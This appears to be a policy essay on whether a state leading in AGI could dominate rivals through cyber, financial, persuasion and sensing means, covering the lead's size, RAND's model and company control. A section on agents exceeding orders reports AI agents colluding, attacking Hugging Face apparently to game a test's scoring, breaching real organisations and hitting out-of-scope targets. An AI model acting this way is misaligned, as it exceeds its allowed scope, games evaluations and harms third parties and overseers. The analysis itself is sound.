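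Labeling messages as AI-generated does not seem to protect people, because studies have not found that labels make the messages less persuasive. Identity checks on social media accounts may do more because they limit how many people the messages reach, but they also make anonymous speech harder for people who have good reasons to want it. Officials can hang up and call back on a number they already have, which would defeat most impersonators.

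Romania took a much more drastic step in December 2024, when its constitutional court cancelled a presidential election after Călin Georgescu, a little-known admirer of Vladimir Putin, won the first round with about 23 percent of the vote. Intelligence files described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok and suggested that Russia was involved. The authorities barred him from the new election, which a pro-European candidate won in May 2025. No one has established how many votes the campaign changed. Cancelling the election kept Georgescu out of office, but it also gave Romanians who already distrusted the state more reason to distrust it.

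States that close their networks have an advantage in persuasion. China blocks most large Western social networks and bars the main American chatbots, while Chinese companies can offer apps and models to much of the world. If China had AGI first, it could try to influence American voters through services they already used, whereas an American government with AGI would first have to get past China's censors. Open countries can remove some of this advantage by restricting foreign services, as the United States did in 2024 when it passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it.

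Getting past the censors might not be enough. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free tools for reaching blocked websites, and found that access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students never used the tools, and hardly any of the others read foreign news. When the researchers encouraged students to read it, many kept doing so and became more critical of their government. AGI might be good at encouraging people in this way, for example through entertainment they wanted to watch. But entertainment can have the opposite effect. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could receive West German television in the 1980s were more satisfied with life under communism, apparently because they used it to relax.

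## Whether the means add up to dominance

None of the five means looks strong enough to subdue a large nuclear power by itself, but a government that can withstand one kind of pressure may still give way to several at once. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on whether the leading state needs all five to work or only some.

### All five or any one

Suppose each of the five means has an 80 percent chance of working (an invented figure) and succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9 percent.

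A state can rely on the higher figure if it only wants to hurt its rival in some way, but it has to rely on the lower one if every step of its plan must work, as with Hopkins's false order to a fleet.

Coercion is somewhere in between. It needs at least one means that can hurt the rival (infrastructure or finance) and probably at least one that the leading state can use to learn where to apply pressure (interception or sensing). The chance of having both is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 percent. But a means counts as working here if the power goes out or the messages become readable, even if the rival still refuses to give in.

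The five means aren't independent, because attacks on infrastructure, interception and persuasion mostly need a way into the rival's networks. Suppose each means has an 80 percent chance of working. If all five were independent, the chance that they all work would be 33 percent, and the chance that the three network-based means all fail would be 0.8 percent. Now suppose those three work whenever the way in stays open and fail whenever it closes, while finance and sensing remain independent. The chance that all five work rises to 51 percent, but the chance that the three network-based means all fail rises to 20 percent.

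That 20 percent depends on the rival, which can choose to close its networks. The leading state would then have only its satellites and its financial power, and both would have to work. Its chance of being able to hurt the rival and know where to apply pressure would fall from 92 to 64 percent.

### What a threat needs

The economist Thomas Schelling set out the basic theory of coercion in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The target has to understand the threat, believe it, and be assured that complying will end the harm. The Elcano Royal Institute (2018), a Spanish think tank, applies much the same conditions to cyber operations and adds that the target must be better off giving in than holding out.

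Schelling thought nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state could use them to hurt an enemy's population without first defeating its army. A state could also do this through computer networks, which is much of why digital dominance seems possible. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, concedes that AGI may create more ways to hurt a population. But he points out that nuclear weapons can already do so on a nearly world-ending scale, so a nuclear-armed rival can answer a threat of blackouts with a much worse one.

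Threats made through networks are hard to understand. In *Cyber Strategy*, a talk about his research, Valeriano (2018) describes cyber operations as covert coercion that usually sends ambiguous signals. If a substation fails, its operator may blame old equipment. Even if the operator finds an intruder, the government may not know what the intruder wants.

Digital means are also hard to make credible without making them easier to counter. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives the example of American submarine tracking. In the 1960s the United States kept secret how well it could follow Soviet missile submarines, because it feared that the Soviets would make them quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did so, and the United States took years to recover part of the tracking ability it had lost. The capability couldn't deter anyone while it was secret,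 and its exposure allowed the Soviets to counter it.

States do sometimes reveal their capabilities. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released its intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to expose Soviet lies about the attack. The intercepts were useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures. Green and Long conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they may be able to duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can counter it.

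With AGI, a state could lose much less by revealing that it can break into a rival's systems. A team that spent a year finding one way into a power grid will guard it, but a state whose AI finds a new one every week can use one up as a demonstration. The leading state might also keep its method secret, as the United States apparently did in the 1980s when it let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked but misled them about how. For example, it could announce the minute at which a town would lose power without revealing how it would cause the outage. This is a real advantage over human hackers, but it helps less if the rival responds by isolating its grid, because engineers can disconnect the cables without knowing how the intruder got in.

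Hidden influence avoids the problem, since it doesn't depend on the target knowing about it and usually works better if the target doesn't. But the leading state can't use it to make demands. A minister who doesn't realise that a foreign state's AI is shaping his briefings can't work out what that state wants or offer it something in return. The leading state would have to steer him through each decision separately. It might get him to delay a missile purchase, but it couldn't tell him to cancel the purchase by Friday without revealing that it had been steering him.

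### A crisis in five stages

Suppose the leading state wants a nuclear-armed rival to close its largest AI laboratory. The rival is about a year from AGI, has 100 mobile missile launchers and does a lot of its trade through banks that the leading state controls. (All of this is invented.)

Preparation takes two years and relies mostly on interception. The leading state learns which ministers doubt that the laboratory is worth a fight, which banks are short of foreign currency and which power stations are hardest to repair. It uses the same access to prepare blackouts. Its satellites record where the launchers go, and a popular AI assistant made by one of its companies gives the rival's citizens a slightly one-sided account of the laboratory's dangers.

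The leading state has to keep all of the rival's thousands of network engineers from noticing what it is doing. Its own agencies also have to pool secrets that they normally keep from each other. Green and Long report that very few American officials know the full range of their country's secret capabilities. Even in classified war games, planners often have to trust that a capability exists, and one participant called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". AGI could combine all of these secrets, but a single leak from that system would then expose them all.

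The leading state then privately warns the rival's president that he has thirty days to close the laboratory. To prove that it is serious, it blacks out a provincial town for ten minutes, at a time it announced to him beforehand. The blackout also makes its financial threat more believable, and intercepted messages show whether the president is frightened. For this stage to succeed, he has to conclude that the leading state could do the same to the capital. The blackout also alerts his engineers to the intruder, and they have to fail to stop it within the thirty days.

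When the deadline passes, the leading state cuts off electricity to three provinces and freezes some of the rival's largest banks, choosing the ones that intercepted messages showed to be weakest. Sensing helps it judge how far it can go with these measures, since launchers leaving their garrisons would suggest that the rival's president feared an attack.

These means interfere with one another when combined. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen 2019) notes that destructive attacks can ruin espionage that relies on long-term access. If the telephone exchanges lose power, the leading state can't listen to them. People without electricity also can't talk to the leading state's chatbot, and the blackout gives them a strong reason to hate that state. To succeed, the pressure has to turn officials against the laboratory faster than it unites them behind the president.

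Dominating a rival also requires that other countries not help that rival, but they might. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 percent, relative to its trade with countries that didn't. Over the same period, trading with China, India and Turkey became cheaper for Russia, perhaps by enough to offset the loss.

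In response, the rival cuts its international internet links, bans the foreign assistant, moves its cabinet's messages to couriers and sends its launchers into the forests. Cutting the links causes most of the damage to the leading state's plan, because it immediately ends most of the interception and persuasion and stops intruders already inside the grid from receiving new instructions. The satellites and the freeze on the banks still work.

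The leading state now has to judge whether the launchers are hiding or preparing to fire, just after losing the messages that would have shown which. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the result can outbid a stronger one. A president who thinks that closing the laboratory would leave his country permanently at the leading state's mercy might accept a very high risk.

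Both sides may still prefer to settle. The leading state can then use satellite sensing to check that the rival has complied, by seeing whether the laboratory's cooling systems have shut down. The rival can see its bank accounts reopen, but it has no equivalent way to tell whether the intruders have left its grid or only hidden themselves better. It also has to worry that giving in once will invite another demand. The history of sanctions offers little reassurance, since Yalcin and colleagues find that governments seldom lift sanctions once they have imposed them.

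The most likely outcome is probably a compromise. The rival might limit the laboratory's work and accept some inspections, and the leading state might release most of the money. The leading state would get better terms than it could have without its digital means, but the rival would not close the laboratory, as the leading state had demanded.

The leading state must succeed at all five stages to get closure. Even if it had a 95 percent chance at each stage, given success in the earlier ones, it would get closure only 77 percent of the time. AGI might raise the odds that high for the preparation stage. There is less reason to expect this at the settlement stage, where the obstacle is the rival's distrust of the leading state, because a more capable intruder is harder to trust.

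### How often coercion has worked

Researchers have counted how often states got what they wanted from sanctions, cyber operations and air power. Their results vary enormously, mostly because they disagree about what to count.

| Instrument | Counted by | Cases | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, 1914–1990 | Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott | 115 | 40 | 35% |
| The same sanctions, recounted | Pape | 115 | 5 | 4% |
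| Cyber operations, 2000–2016 | Valeriano and Jensen | 272 | 11 | 4% |
| Air power, 1917–1999 | Horowitz and Reiter | 53 | 19 | 36% |

The argument about sanctions is the oldest. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott credited sanctions with 40 successes. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 and accepted only five. He found that force had settled 18 of them, that in eight there was no evidence that the target had made the demanded concession, that six didn't meet his definition of economic sanctions, and that three were impossible to judge. He also rejected the political scientist David Baldwin's view that hurting a target that defies demands is already a partial success, because on that definition sanctions could never fail. Hufbauer, introducing his own findings in the online magazine Cato Unbound, acknowledged that success depends on who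 is judging it.

Pape's standard is the right one for a claim about digital dominance, which says that a state could dominate its rivals without force. But both counts probably understate what financial power can do, because they cover only imposed sanctions and so leave out targets that gave in to a threat. The remaining cases are weighted towards governments that had already decided to hold out.

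The cyber figure has a different flaw. Newsome (2018), in *Cyber Strategy*, reviewed a book in which Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness put the success rate at 5.7 percent of 192 episodes. He objected that most of these operations never tried to change the target's behaviour, since spying makes no demands. The objection is fair, as 148 of Valeriano and Jensen's 272 operations were espionage. But even if all 11 successes came from the other 124, the rate would be only about 9 percent.

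Newsome also disputes the book's decision to count the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures as a failure. The hackers demanded that Sony drop a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. Cinemas and Sony gave in, though Sony later released the film for download. Counting the attack as a success would raise the success rate by about half a percentage point.

The 11 successes offer some support for premise 4, because in every one the state combined its cyber operation with other instruments, such as diplomacy, sanctions or military threats. But the concessions were sometimes temporary, and most of the cases were American counterespionage operations, usually against China or Russia. They are evidence that hacking can add to a powerful state's other forms of pressure, but not that it can replace them.

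Air power's much higher success rate of 36 percent includes threats that worked without an attack, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) found that coercion was more likely to succeed when the target's military was vulnerable, and less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leader. The vulnerability of the target's civilians made no difference.

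In *Hammer and Anvil*, Pape reaches a similar conclusion from 40 bombing campaigns. Governments gave in when they could no longer achieve their military aims, which he calls denial, and rarely if ever because bombing hurt their civilians. American bombing of North Vietnam failed from 1965 to 1968, when the North was supporting a guerrilla war. A similar campaign had modest success in 1972, after the North switched to a conventional invasion that aircraft and South Vietnamese troops could stop.

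This makes dominance by digital means less likely, because blackouts and frozen bank accounts mostly hurt civilians. AGI might make such attacks much more harmful, but the governments in Pape's cases held out even under bombing.

His account of how denial works is also the best model for what premise 4 requires. Air and ground power are more effective together because escaping one exposes an army to the other. If the army masses its troops to resist a ground attack, it becomes an easy target for aircraft, and if it scatters to escape the aircraft, ground forces can defeat it piece by piece.

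A rival under digital attack can stay connected and remain open to spying and sabotage, or disconnect and slow its own businesses and ministries. But it can choose when to disconnect, keep its domestic networks running and reconnect the parts it needs most. The pressure is also weaker than in an attack backed by an invasion, because there is no army to exploit the confusion. The leading state has to hope that the disruption from disconnecting is enough by itself.

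### The same crisis in a small state

Suppose the leading state demands that a country of five million people with no nuclear weapons stop hosting a rival's data centres. The country's government runs on the leading state's cloud services, its banks borrow in the leading state's currency, and its public services depend on AI that the leading state's companies could switch off.

Almost every stage is easier. Preparation requires almost no hacking, because the leading state already has legal authority over the systems. It can give its warning in public and begin the pressure by issuing an order to a few companies. Any one of the cloud, the banks or the AI might be enough, so the odds are closer to the "at least one" figure than to the "all five" figure.

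Disconnecting doesn't help the small country much, because the leading state is already threatening to cut it off and disconnecting would only do that sooner. The small country also can't raise the risk of nuclear war, because it has no nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that these weapons keep North Korea safe from invasion by countries with vastly larger economies, and that before they existed a state like North Korea would have been basically helpless without a great-power ally. The small country is still in that position. A settlement is also easier to reach, because the country can see that its services are running again, though it has no more protection than before against a second demand.

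A small country under pressure from the leading state would probably give up its data centres, but not its independence. Pape argues that nationalism makes even weak states willing to endure considerable punishment, and Cuba's government outlasted decades of American sanctions, though it had Soviet help for much of that time. A small country has much less reason to give in if it can get money, computing and AI from another great power, so the leading state's power over its weakest targets depends partly on whether its strongest rivals can supply them.

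## Whether a lead lasts, turns into power and stays under control

Premise 1 concerns how long the lead lasts. The longer it lasts, the later a rival could offer other countries AI nearly as good as the leading state's. Events in 2026 also gave reasons to doubt premise 2, that the leading state can direct its AI.

### How far ahead the United States is

The best-measured lead is America's over China, in models that fall short of AGI. The estimates below, except AISI's figure for cyber tasks, come from Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

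| Who made the estimate | What they compared | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index | Scores of each country's best model, March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the best models of any kind | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | China's GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
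| CAISI, a US government agency | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five fields | about 8 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and Western models, if limits on chips and copying bite | up to 9 months |

The Stanford report called the gap "effectively closed", but its figure is a difference in scores, which is a poor guide to how many months China would need to catch up. Rankings also change quickly. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, published just after China's Kimi K3 model came out, a technology executive predicted that the gap would soon disappear. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, after four American companies had released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best American model scored 65 on the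 same index and the best Chinese one 47, though a recent change to the index's tests had slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

CAISI says the gap is widening, but it has an obvious interest in the question, and the independent index showed a fairly steady gap when CAISI published its figure. DeepSeek, which also has an interest, presented V4 Pro as roughly level with GPT-5.4, while CAISI's private tests put it closer to GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but did worse in software and cybersecurity, which matter more for most of the five digital means.

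China's lag may grow because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. US security agencies have accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively, but several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it.

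How much of China's ability is its own therefore matters as much as how many months it is behind. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China gets from its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, espionage, distillation and other routes. A rival that mostly copies will speed up whenever the leader does, but it can't overtake by copying. If American companies slowed down, a copier would close most of the gap and then slow down too, whereas a rival with enough ability of its own would go past them.

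These estimates all compare released models. A laboratory may have a much better model that it has not released, so the true American lead could be longer or shorter than any figure in the table.

### What six months is worth

If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, a six-month lead is worth a factor of

2^(6/4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8.

With a six-month lead, the leader's best AI can do tasks that take a person 28 hours when the rival's can do tasks that take 10, a factor of 2.8. A three-month lead would give a factor of 1.7, and a nine-month lead 4.8. A six-month lead means that the leader has AI that can do any given job six months before the rival does, but it doesn't make the leader 2.8 times as powerful.

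Armed forces and industries usually need far longer than that to put anything new into use. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes were expected to take almost 12 years, on average, to deliver even a first usable version. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), puts the time needed to build a chip plant at 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data centre at 1.25 to 5.5 years.

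Slow fielding doesn't shorten the lead by itself, because the rival has to go through it too. What counts is the difference between them:

lead in use = lead in AI + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time.

If both states need three years to field a system, the leader still has it six months before the rival. If the rival needs only two and a half years, the lead disappears, and if it needs four, the lead grows to eighteen months. So on a three-year project, a rival that adopts AI in one-sixth less time makes up the leader's whole six-month head start in developing it. The rival also has three years to notice what the leader is building.

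A state can copy a hacking or translation program to all its agencies in days, so nearly all of a six-month lead remains. But satellites take years to build, and other countries take years to become dependent on the leader's banks or clouds. In the hypothetical crisis over the rival's laboratory, the leading state prepared for two years. A rival six months behind would have had the same AI for the last eighteen months, unless AGI made the preparation much quicker.

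The lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research and only the leader benefits. METR's central estimate was that AI research at Anthropic was going about twice as fast as before. If the leader's pace doubled and the rival's didn't, the leader's AI would go from handling tasks 2.8 times as long as the rival's AI could handle to tasks about 23 times as long within a year. If both paces doubled, the ratio would stay at 2.8 and the rival would be only three months behind.

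### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Sytsma's report is the most careful attempt to work out which of these happens. He models two rival economies and tracks four gaps between them:

- Technology (Δx), or how good each side's AI is.
- Deployment (Δz), or how much of the economy's work the AI does.
- Hardware (Δh), the chips, data centres and power available to run it.
- Capital (Δκ), other productive assets such as factories.

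Each gap is a difference in logarithms, so a constant gap means that one side stays the same number of times ahead. The gap in income per person is

Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz).

Hardware isn't in this formula because it affects income by limiting deployment.

The technology gap and the deployment gap widen each other. Better AI gets wider use, and Sytsma calls the strength of this effect ρ. Wider use gives developers experience that improves the AI (β), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). Meanwhile, the follower copies the leader's technology, and the leader runs out of new places to use it. These forces make the technology gap change at a rate λx and the deployment gap at a rate λz. A negative rate means that the gap tends to close.

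Once the initial head start has worn off, and if neither side is short of hardware, the model reduces to two equations:

yearly change in technology gap = λx × Δx + β × Δz

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × Δx + λz × Δz

With both λs negative, the lead widens by itself if

β × ρ > λx × λz.

The lead grows when use and improvement reinforce each other faster than copying and saturation reduce it. If both gaps fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so β and ρ each need to be only slightly above 0.2 for the lead to grow. Below that, the two economies converge.

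λx could also be positive. Better AI would then speed up the leader's AI research faster than the follower could copy the results, which is what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. The lead would widen even if wider use taught the developers nothing.

A hardware shortage slows the leader, because only AI that is running produces income and experience. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on chips and data centres, it overcomes the shortage first, while the follower remains short of hardware. Slow investment in other capital delays the widening of the lead but does not prevent it.

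Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and random values for the uncertain quantities. The two sides converged in about a fifth of the runs. The length of the head start hardly changed that share, but longer head starts made very large gaps more common. With a three-month head start, the leader became at least 100 times as rich per person in 39 to 46 percent of runs, depending on how fast investment responded, compared with 58 to 62 percent with a 24-month head start. In the runs that diverged without reaching that level, the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average at the end.

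These shares aren't probabilities, and most of the dramatic results come from one assumption. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of his runs, or roughly 2,500, had self-improving AI from the start. Of those, 1,942 reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so did, nearly all through reinvestment in hardware.

The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess, because Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software would stay out of the follower's reach despite copying. People disagree about that share. If rivals can copy nearly everything within months, λx would be much lower and there would be far fewer runaway leads.

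Sytsma also tested how the follower might respond once the leader is five times as rich. Denial restricts the leader's chips and slows its research, while containment limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each response prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

| Response | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium strength | 6.2 | 67.5 |
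| Denial, strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, medium strength | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Containment, strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs. Acting earlier usually helped more than acting more forcefully. With self-improving AI, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early, and much less often if it began later. Sytsma concludes that a follower who waits for proof of a runaway lead may have waited too long. It's less clear that the follower could do any of this, since in 2026 the United States had both the lead and most of the power to restrict other countries' chips.

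The model assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that it does what its owners want. It leaves out alliances and military responses, and keeps the feedbacks equally strong for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if copying got easier as the gap grew, the lead would eventually stop growing, though at a very large size. An extension in which AGI only partly replaces workers still allows runaway leads.

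Even in the fast runs, with self-improving AI, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, which is slow compared with the race between laboratories. Sytsma also points out that such a gap would not amount to dominance. Income per person in the United States may already be about a hundred times North Korea's (nobody knows North Korea's very well), yet the United States hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

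### Turning AI into power

Sytsma leaves open how economic strength becomes political or military strength. That conversion is the subject of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), in which Jacob Stokes proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China:

1. Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity.
2. More influence over the world's information.
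3. New military capabilities.
4. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI stops doing what people want.
5. Political effects that follow from AGI's arrival.

The list is useful because it includes ways the leading state could lose power. Losing control of AGI would hurt the state that had it, and perhaps everyone else. The political effects could strengthen or weaken that state, and Stokes wants the United States to soften AGI's impact on society so that Americans don't turn on one another.

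Stokes argues that AGI wouldn't automatically give a country geopolitical dominance. It would have to do specific valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not. For example, a spy agency that already reads a ministry's mail through a bribed clerk gains little from an expensive AI that breaks into the same mail. Stokes also warns that AGI might arrive gradually or without outsiders being able to tell. In that case the leading state might not know it was leading, and its rivals would have less reason to believe its threats.

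Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, makes the opposing case that the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. One of his arguments is that growth might keep accelerating after AGI, so that the same delay would leave the follower relatively poorer every year. If economies grow 3 percent a year, a country one year behind an otherwise equal leader is about 3 percent poorer. If they double every year, it is half as rich. If they double every month, the leader is 4,096 times as rich as the follower.

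Aschenbrenner's scenario in Situational Awareness has slower growth, in the tens of percent a year. At 30 percent a year against a rival's 3 percent, the leader's economy would grow about tenfold relative to the rival's in a decade. Both scenarios require mines, factories and power stations to multiply almost as readily as software, but a chip plant currently takes years to build. Davidson also leaves aside whether other countries would use force before the leader got too far ahead.

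Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, thinks neither the United States nor China is likely to pull far ahead. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he says the two countries are competing in several fields at once, and that an edge in one doesn't automatically bring an edge in the others. American companies have the best models and most of the world's AI computing power, but for many everyday uses the two countries' best models already differ only marginally. Kahl expects American companies to lead in advanced AI services while Chinese ones spread cheaper models around the world and put AI into machines and factories. In an earlier piece, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into national security agencies and another to bring it into the economy.

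The technology analyst Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, is similarly sceptical of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks the United States has to generate more electricity, rebuild its manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI, or China might do better once computing power stops being the main constraint.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, a China analyst, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that nobody could win an AI arms race between the United States and China, partly because American chip controls were pushing Chinese companies to become more efficient and self-reliant. DeepSeek is now moving to Huawei's chips, which fits their argument, but Zhipu's reported delays suggest that the controls also hurt Chinese companies.

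The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the most developed argument about adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies technologies used throughout the economy, such as electricity and computers. He finds that the country that gained most from them was the one that spread them most widely, and that this depended more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power, largely because it trained many mechanical engineers and used new machine tools across its industries. In the 1980s Japan was ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States gained more from computers.

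Ding's argument suggests that being first to AGI would matter less than what happens in the years after. It doesn't favour China in particular, since in other work he finds that China is worse at spreading new technologies through its economy than at inventing them.

One argument for a runaway lead is that AGI could do much of the work of its own adoption, whereas every technology Ding studied needed people to learn it, install it and reorganise their work around it. This argument is good for office work and software but weaker where adoption depends on building permits, new power lines or a general's willingness to trust a machine. The leading state should therefore expect to gain quickly in hacking and intelligence, and much more slowly in the industry and weapons that would make its position permanent.

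### AI that goes beyond its orders

A state that turns AGI into power still has to control it. Several times in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) did things nobody had authorised.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them. OpenAI did not recognise that the attackers were probably its own agents until about a week after the attack ended.

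Anthropic disclosed the same month that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September OpenAI said its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI also dropped plans to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October, because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits set for it, according to Reuters.

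More capable models may exceed their instructions more often. The Next Web reports that in an AISI simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, but two models are too few to show a trend.

None of this shows that the models had long-term aims of their own. Most of the incidents happened during tests or training, and the companies eventually stopped them. But coercion needs more precise control than an ordinary cyberattack. A leading state that means to black out one provincial town for ten minutes has to be sure its agents won't touch the hospitals in the next town or the rival's nuclear command network. If they do, the rival's president can't tell whether it was a mistake, and may not believe the leading state when it says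 it was.

Pausing to deal with a loss of control also uses up the lead. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the end of that month. A few such pauses could use up a six-month lead, so a government in a race has a strong reason to skip them. Katzke and Futerman worried that a fast-growing lead is also the hardest to control, and that worry looks more practical after 2026 than it did when they wrote.

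### Who can give the orders

The leading state may not own its AI. The American government owned the first atomic bombs, but private companies own the best American models and decide how to train them. In a 2026 Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one between the superpowers and the other among about five companies. A May 2026 CNAS report advises governments to use their position as customers to demand safe and secure AI. That gives governments some influence, but the companies can refuse.

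Anthropic did so in 2026. It had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the department demanded that Anthropic drop those two limits and allow "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. His department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

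Anthropic challenged measures taken under two laws and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California threw out the declaration made under one law, which requires an adversary who intends sabotage or subversion. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a supplier does to its product, whatever the motive. The ban covers Defense Department work, and the rest of the government can still use Claude.

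The evidence in the case bears on premise 2. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and Anthropic had said that an operation the department was considering would break the company's terms. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. Because Anthropic trains its restrictions into Claude, the model could refuse a commander's request even if nobody at the company knew about the operation.

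Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court to refuse. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably take the case.

Whatever the court decides, the ban deprived the American armed forces of one of the best American models and didn't give the government a version of Claude without restrictions. The armed forces could turn to another supplier, which works as long as several companies are about equally good. If a single company reached AGI first, the government would have no comparable supplier, and that company could set conditions on how the state used its lead.

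The government could then try to take the company over, as it does in RAND's "The New '90s" scenario. It would get the computers and the models, but it would also need the engineers, who could resign. It might also have to retrain the models to remove restrictions, which would use up some of the lead. However, a takeover would reduce the danger, described in Hopkins's thesis, that the executive who controls the AI uses it for himself.

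China's government has more control over its companies. In November 2020 its regulators halted a share sale by the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. A Chinese laboratory that reached AGI would probably find it harder to refuse the army than Anthropic did. But Stokes finds that AGI isn't the guiding aim of China's AI developers the way it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Political control over a company also doesn't stop its AI agents from exceeding their orders.

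## What rivals can do in response

A rival with weaker AI than the leading state has at least five ways to resist. Premise 5 holds only if all of them fail or come too late.

| Response | When it has to begin | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threats | Years ahead, for a state without the bomb | A risk of nuclear war | The dispute is too small for anyone to believe the threat |
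| Sabotage of the leader's AI | Before that AI can guard its own data centres | Retaliation, perhaps war | The rival acts too late or on bad intelligence |
| Disconnection | Before the crisis, so that domestic substitutes exist | Lost trade and slower growth | Intruders are already inside, or the country can't manage alone |
| Alliances | Before the leader has stockpiled what it needs from others | Shared secrets and some independence | Members make separate deals with the leader |
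| Copying or theft | Before the leader closes off its laboratories | Little money for the copy, a lot for chips to run it | The copy is out of date, or the thief can't run enough of it |

### Nuclear threats

AGI could make better or faster decisions in war than people. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that neither advantage would be decisive against a major power.

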